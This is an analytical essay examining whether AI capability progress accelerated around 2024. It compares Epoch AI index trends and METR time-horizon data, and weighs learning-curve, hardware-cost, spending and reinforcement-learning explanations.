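Epoch AI fits separate lines to models with and without reasoning, counting only those that set a record for their group on release. The best models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year on its index from March 2023 to February 2025, while the best reasoning models gained about 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026. The reasoning models also started about 5 points above the line for models without reasoning, or roughly nine months of progress at the slower rate.

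In an earlier analysis that did not sort models by type, Epoch AI fitted a line that could bend once, at whatever date best matched the data. In the best fit, the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024. The 90% intervals were March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend and 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up. That range of dates ends just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, in September 2024. But the line had to be continuous, so a sudden jump in September would probably look like a bend a few months earlier.

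METR's time horizon also points to a faster pace. The paper that introduced it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The later chart described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, a 75% acceleration. Epoch AI's analysis of METR's data found an acceleration of only 40%, starting in October 2024.

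The size of the acceleration depends heavily on the starting date. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for the best model at the beginning and end of each period.

| Period | Models | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2023 | GLaM to GPT-4 | 17 | 13 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| April to September 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo to o1-mini | 9 | 21 |
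| September 2024 to August 2025 | o1-mini to GPT-5 | 13 | 15 |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 15 |

The recent pace is more than ten times that of the year after GPT-4, but hardly faster than the pace before GPT-4. Some of the acceleration may therefore be a recovery from an unusually slow year. But the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. GLaM's 90% interval runs from 89 to 116, and if its true score were 116, the pace before GPT-4 would fall to about 8 points a year. The time horizon is better evidence on this point because its record goes back to 2019.

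The index's scale is arbitrary and not proportional to benchmark scores, so a trend that bends on it could be straight on another scale. The time horizon has a meaningful unit, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used until recently. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

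Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar limit. Progress sped up on three of its four measures, all of which rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Progress was linear on the fourth, WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

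Progress on real work may be slower still. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. On OpenAI's internal research tasks, the time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies. But four months is a short period, and researchers may give harder tasks to better models, which would hide some of the improvement.

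Anthropic may have sped up again since October 2025. METR's central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Epoch AI's scores suggest that it falls because Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors. Anthropic's best public model gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and 22 a year from then until June 2026, but it started the second period 3 points behind GPT-5 and ended it with the record. The record rose at a steady 15 points a year. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) adds that METR's estimate includes unreleased models, and that Anthropic's own earlier figure was 1.7.

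The evidence supports a faster pace since 2024 on tasks that a program can check. It mostly suggests a single change to a new steady rate rather than a rate that keeps rising. Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve. Separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning predicted later results best, but several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well.

### Whether experience grew faster beforehand

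The obvious measures of experience did not speed up when AI progress did. Growth in the computing power of chips sold slowed after 2023. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train the leading language models has grown at a roughly constant rate of fivefold a year since 2020.

If training computation grows fivefold every year, the running total does too, and each year's training accounts for about 80% of all the computation ever used. Fivefold growth is 2.3 doublings a year, so the index rose by about 2.6 points per doubling before reasoning models and 6 points per doubling afterwards. An experience curve with a fixed slope would give the same gain per doubling. To raise the pace from 6 to 14 points a year on such a curve, training computation would have had to grow about 43-fold a year, which observers would have noticed.

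The experience explanation fits the timing only partly, even if learning lags chip sales by a year. Its supporters could argue that sales are the wrong thing to count, because companies do most of their learning while they use chips, a year or more after buying them. With a one-year delay, the sales boom of 2023 would take effect in 2024, when the index sped up. But sales growth slowed in 2024, so progress should then have slowed in 2025, and it did not.

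The delay fits the acceleration better when applied to the running total of all chips. With the earlier allowance for chips sold before 2023, the total grew 2.7-fold in 2023, 3.4-fold in 2024 and 3.2-fold in 2025, so it predicts no slowdown. This total can explain the acceleration only if it grew more slowly before the boom, at about 1.7-fold a year. That is possible, but Epoch AI's quarterly sales data begin in 2023 and cannot show whether it happened. The extra chips also did not make the largest training runs grow faster, so they would have had to speed up progress in some other way, such as by letting researchers run more experiments.

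The relevant experience could also come from something other than chips:

- **Training runs.** If developers learn by training models, the number of runs should have risen sharply before the acceleration. Epoch AI's list has about 50 models released in 2023, 60 in 2024 and 60 in 2025. Counting from 2023, the running total roughly doubled in 2024 and grew by only about half in 2025. The list leaves out models that companies never released.
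- **Experiments.** Researchers probably learn most from these, and laboratories run far more of them than they release models. If experiments explain the acceleration, their number or size should have jumped in late 2023 or early 2024. The laboratories have not published figures that would show whether it did.
- **Tokens served.** Companies that run models for millions of users should learn to do it more cheaply, and demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. There is no good public record of cumulative tokens, and cheaper tokens do not by themselves make a model more capable.

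A blog post by Huijzer estimates a learning rate for AI of 77% from token prices, but this figure is the fall in price per year, from about $20 per million tokens in early 2023 to $1 in early 2025. A learning rate is the fall per doubling of cumulative output. If the total number of tokens ever served grew 100-fold in those two years, the learning rate would be 36%. If it grew 10,000-fold, the rate would be 20%. The prices are also for different models, so they reflect more than what companies learned by serving tokens.

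Finally, developers might learn more per chip from a better hardware generation. Larger clusters let researchers test ideas that fail or give no benefit at small scale, so they may have learned more from a year on Hopper chips than from a year on the previous generation. The timing is plausible, since the first Hopper chips went on sale in late 2022. If this explanation is right, Blackwell should have accelerated progress again. The index rose no faster in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, but operators took a long time to get Blackwell racks working reliably, so the effect could still appear.

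The problem with this reply is that nobody has measured how much researchers learn from using each generation of chips. If the only evidence that they learned more from Hopper is that AI progress sped up, the argument is circular. An independent test could compare how many useful results similar research teams obtained per experiment on each generation.

### Whether the experience carried over

In most of the cases studied, experience carried over only partly from one generation to the next. Even full carry-over would lower costs only once, so it would not explain a lasting change of pace. To explain the acceleration, carry-over would also have had to increase around 2024. The available evidence suggests it decreased, since the move from Hopper servers to Blackwell racks made much of what operators knew less useful.

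Newcomers provide another test, because a firm with little experience should stay far behind if experience built up inside a company is decisive. Irwin and Klenow reasoned in the same way about newcomers to memory chips. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, scored 139.7 on Epoch AI's index. The first model to score that high was OpenAI's o1, released only a month earlier. DeepSeek's success is compatible with learning that spreads quickly between companies, but it makes each company's own experience look less important.

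### From cheaper chips to better models

Cheaper computing power can improve AI by making larger training runs affordable, but most of the growth in these runs came from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year while training computation rises fivefold. The remaining factor of 1.43 is close to the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 78% of the growth and cheaper computing for 22%. If chips had stopped getting cheaper but spending had risen at the same rate, training computation would still have grown 3.5-fold a year.

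Experience can account for only part of that 22%, because research and new designs also made chips better. Even if learning had suddenly doubled the rate at which computing gets cheaper, training computation would have grown about sevenfold a year instead of fivefold. That is 22% faster on a logarithmic scale, whereas the pace of the index more than doubled.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, give computing a larger role. They combine the stock of computing power, K, with the number of people in computing research, L, to explain AI output, Y:

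Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

A is a constant. They estimate K from American investment in computers, the price of computing and the rate at which computers wear out or become obsolete. They use the number of computer scientists and systems analysts for L. They measure output by AI papers, patents, chess ratings, two standard benchmarks and their own index, which covers 8,858 task-dataset combinations.

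The exponents come from labour's share of income, not from a fit to these outputs. In a competitive market where this formula holds, labour's exponent equals its share of income, and pay makes up about 80% of the value added by American research firms. Doubling the number of researchers therefore raises output by 74%, while doubling computing power raises it by only 15%.

Computing power still dominates in Douglas and Verstyuk's account because it grows much faster than the number of researchers. If computing power doubles every two years, it adds about 7% a year to output, while 3% annual growth in the number of researchers would add only 2.4%. Moore's law, as they use the term, accounts for nearly all the growth in computing power, since investment grew much less than the price of computing fell. Their formula implies that output doubles about every ten years, which matches the long-run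 growth in papers and patents.

Benchmark performance improved much faster, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. With an exponent of 0.2, that would require computing power for AI to double every six or seven months. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest AI's share of all computing has risen, though their model holds it constant. Nvidia's revenue grew from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. A rising share can explain faster progress for a while, but the share cannot exceed 100%, and it rises because of buyers' choices rather than cheaper chips.

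The study supports the idea that computing power contributes to AI progress, but it does not test whether experience made computing cheaper, because its formula has no term for cumulative output. The labour data also cover far more people than just AI researchers, and the series for one benchmark has only nine observations. The paper appeared in January 2025, too early to test the recent acceleration.

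### Reasoning models and other rival explanations

Reasoning models fit the timing better. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training process rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI's scores allow some close comparisons between reasoning models and similar models without reasoning.

| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Time between releases | Difference in score |
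|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 25 days | 6.6 points |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | Qwen3-235B Thinking | None | 5.7 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 41 days | 1 point |

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and its hardware experience can hardly have changed much in the 25 days between them. Yet the difference between the two models is about a year of progress at the pace of models without reasoning. Gemini's small gain shows that the benefit of reasoning varied, at least in early versions.

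The pattern across tasks fits too. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and those are the areas where Epoch AI found acceleration. Cheaper or better-used chips should help more evenly across tasks, so they do not explain why progress on WeirdML did not accelerate.

These comparisons explain a one-time jump in performance better than a lasting increase in its growth rate. Performance may have grown faster because reinforcement learning started with a tiny share of training computation and could expand quickly. If total training computation grows fivefold a year and laboratories raise reinforcement learning's share from 1% to 50% over two years, the computation used for reinforcement learning grows about 35-fold a year. Its growth falls back to fivefold a year once the share stops rising. An informal forecast in early 2026 used similar reasoning to predict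 that the time horizon would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027. Growth in Epoch AI's index had not slowed by June 2026.

Epoch AI also counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so its later trend includes the effects of anything else that changed around that time. Epoch AI notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more computation per answer within the same few months.

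Extra computation at the time of use cannot explain all of the acceleration. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests in which the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The model's 50% time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, although the tasks were nearly too easy to give a precise figure. Under an earlier forecast, based on data up to April 2026, such horizons would exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. So the underlying models also improved quickly, though training on long chains of reasoning may have contributed.

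Higher spending is harder to separate from the other explanations. Epoch AI's sales figures imply that spending on AI chips tripled in 2024 but grew by only about 60% in 2025. If spending directly determined the pace of progress, progress should have slowed in 2025 or soon after. A larger budget could have a delayed effect by funding experiments, but there is too little data to test this, as with the experience explanation.

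AI assistance probably came too late to start the acceleration, since the index sped up before there was conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Lorica notes that METR thought other factors probably contributed more than AI in late 2025, even at Anthropic. AI may well be sustaining the pace now.

### Cheaper hardware as an enabling condition

Experience could still have mattered by making reasoning methods affordable. A laboratory can't use a method that needs a lot of computation until its budget multiplied by performance per dollar is large enough. Steady learning could bring a laboratory to that threshold, and the new method could then abruptly change the pace of progress even though learning had not sped up.

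Growth in training computation gives a rough idea of what cheaper hardware contributed. If the computation a given budget could buy grew 1.43-fold a year from 2020 to 2024, it would have grown about 4.2-fold in total. Without that gain, laboratories raising their spending 3.5-fold a year would have reached the same computation about 14 months later. If experience produced half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, it brought the date forward by about seven months.

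Computing power hardly became cheaper to buy just before the change, but token prices fell sharply. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $15 for GPT-4o in May 2024, according to Huijzer's table. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would have cost 60 cents at the old price and 15 cents at the new one. Better software, smaller models or lower profit margins must account for most of that fall, and programmers' experience could have helped improve the software.

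If cheaper computing mattered in this way, the next fall in its cost would not necessarily speed up AI progress again. Rubin could make existing methods much cheaper without changing the trend, unless the savings let laboratories use a method they cannot yet afford.
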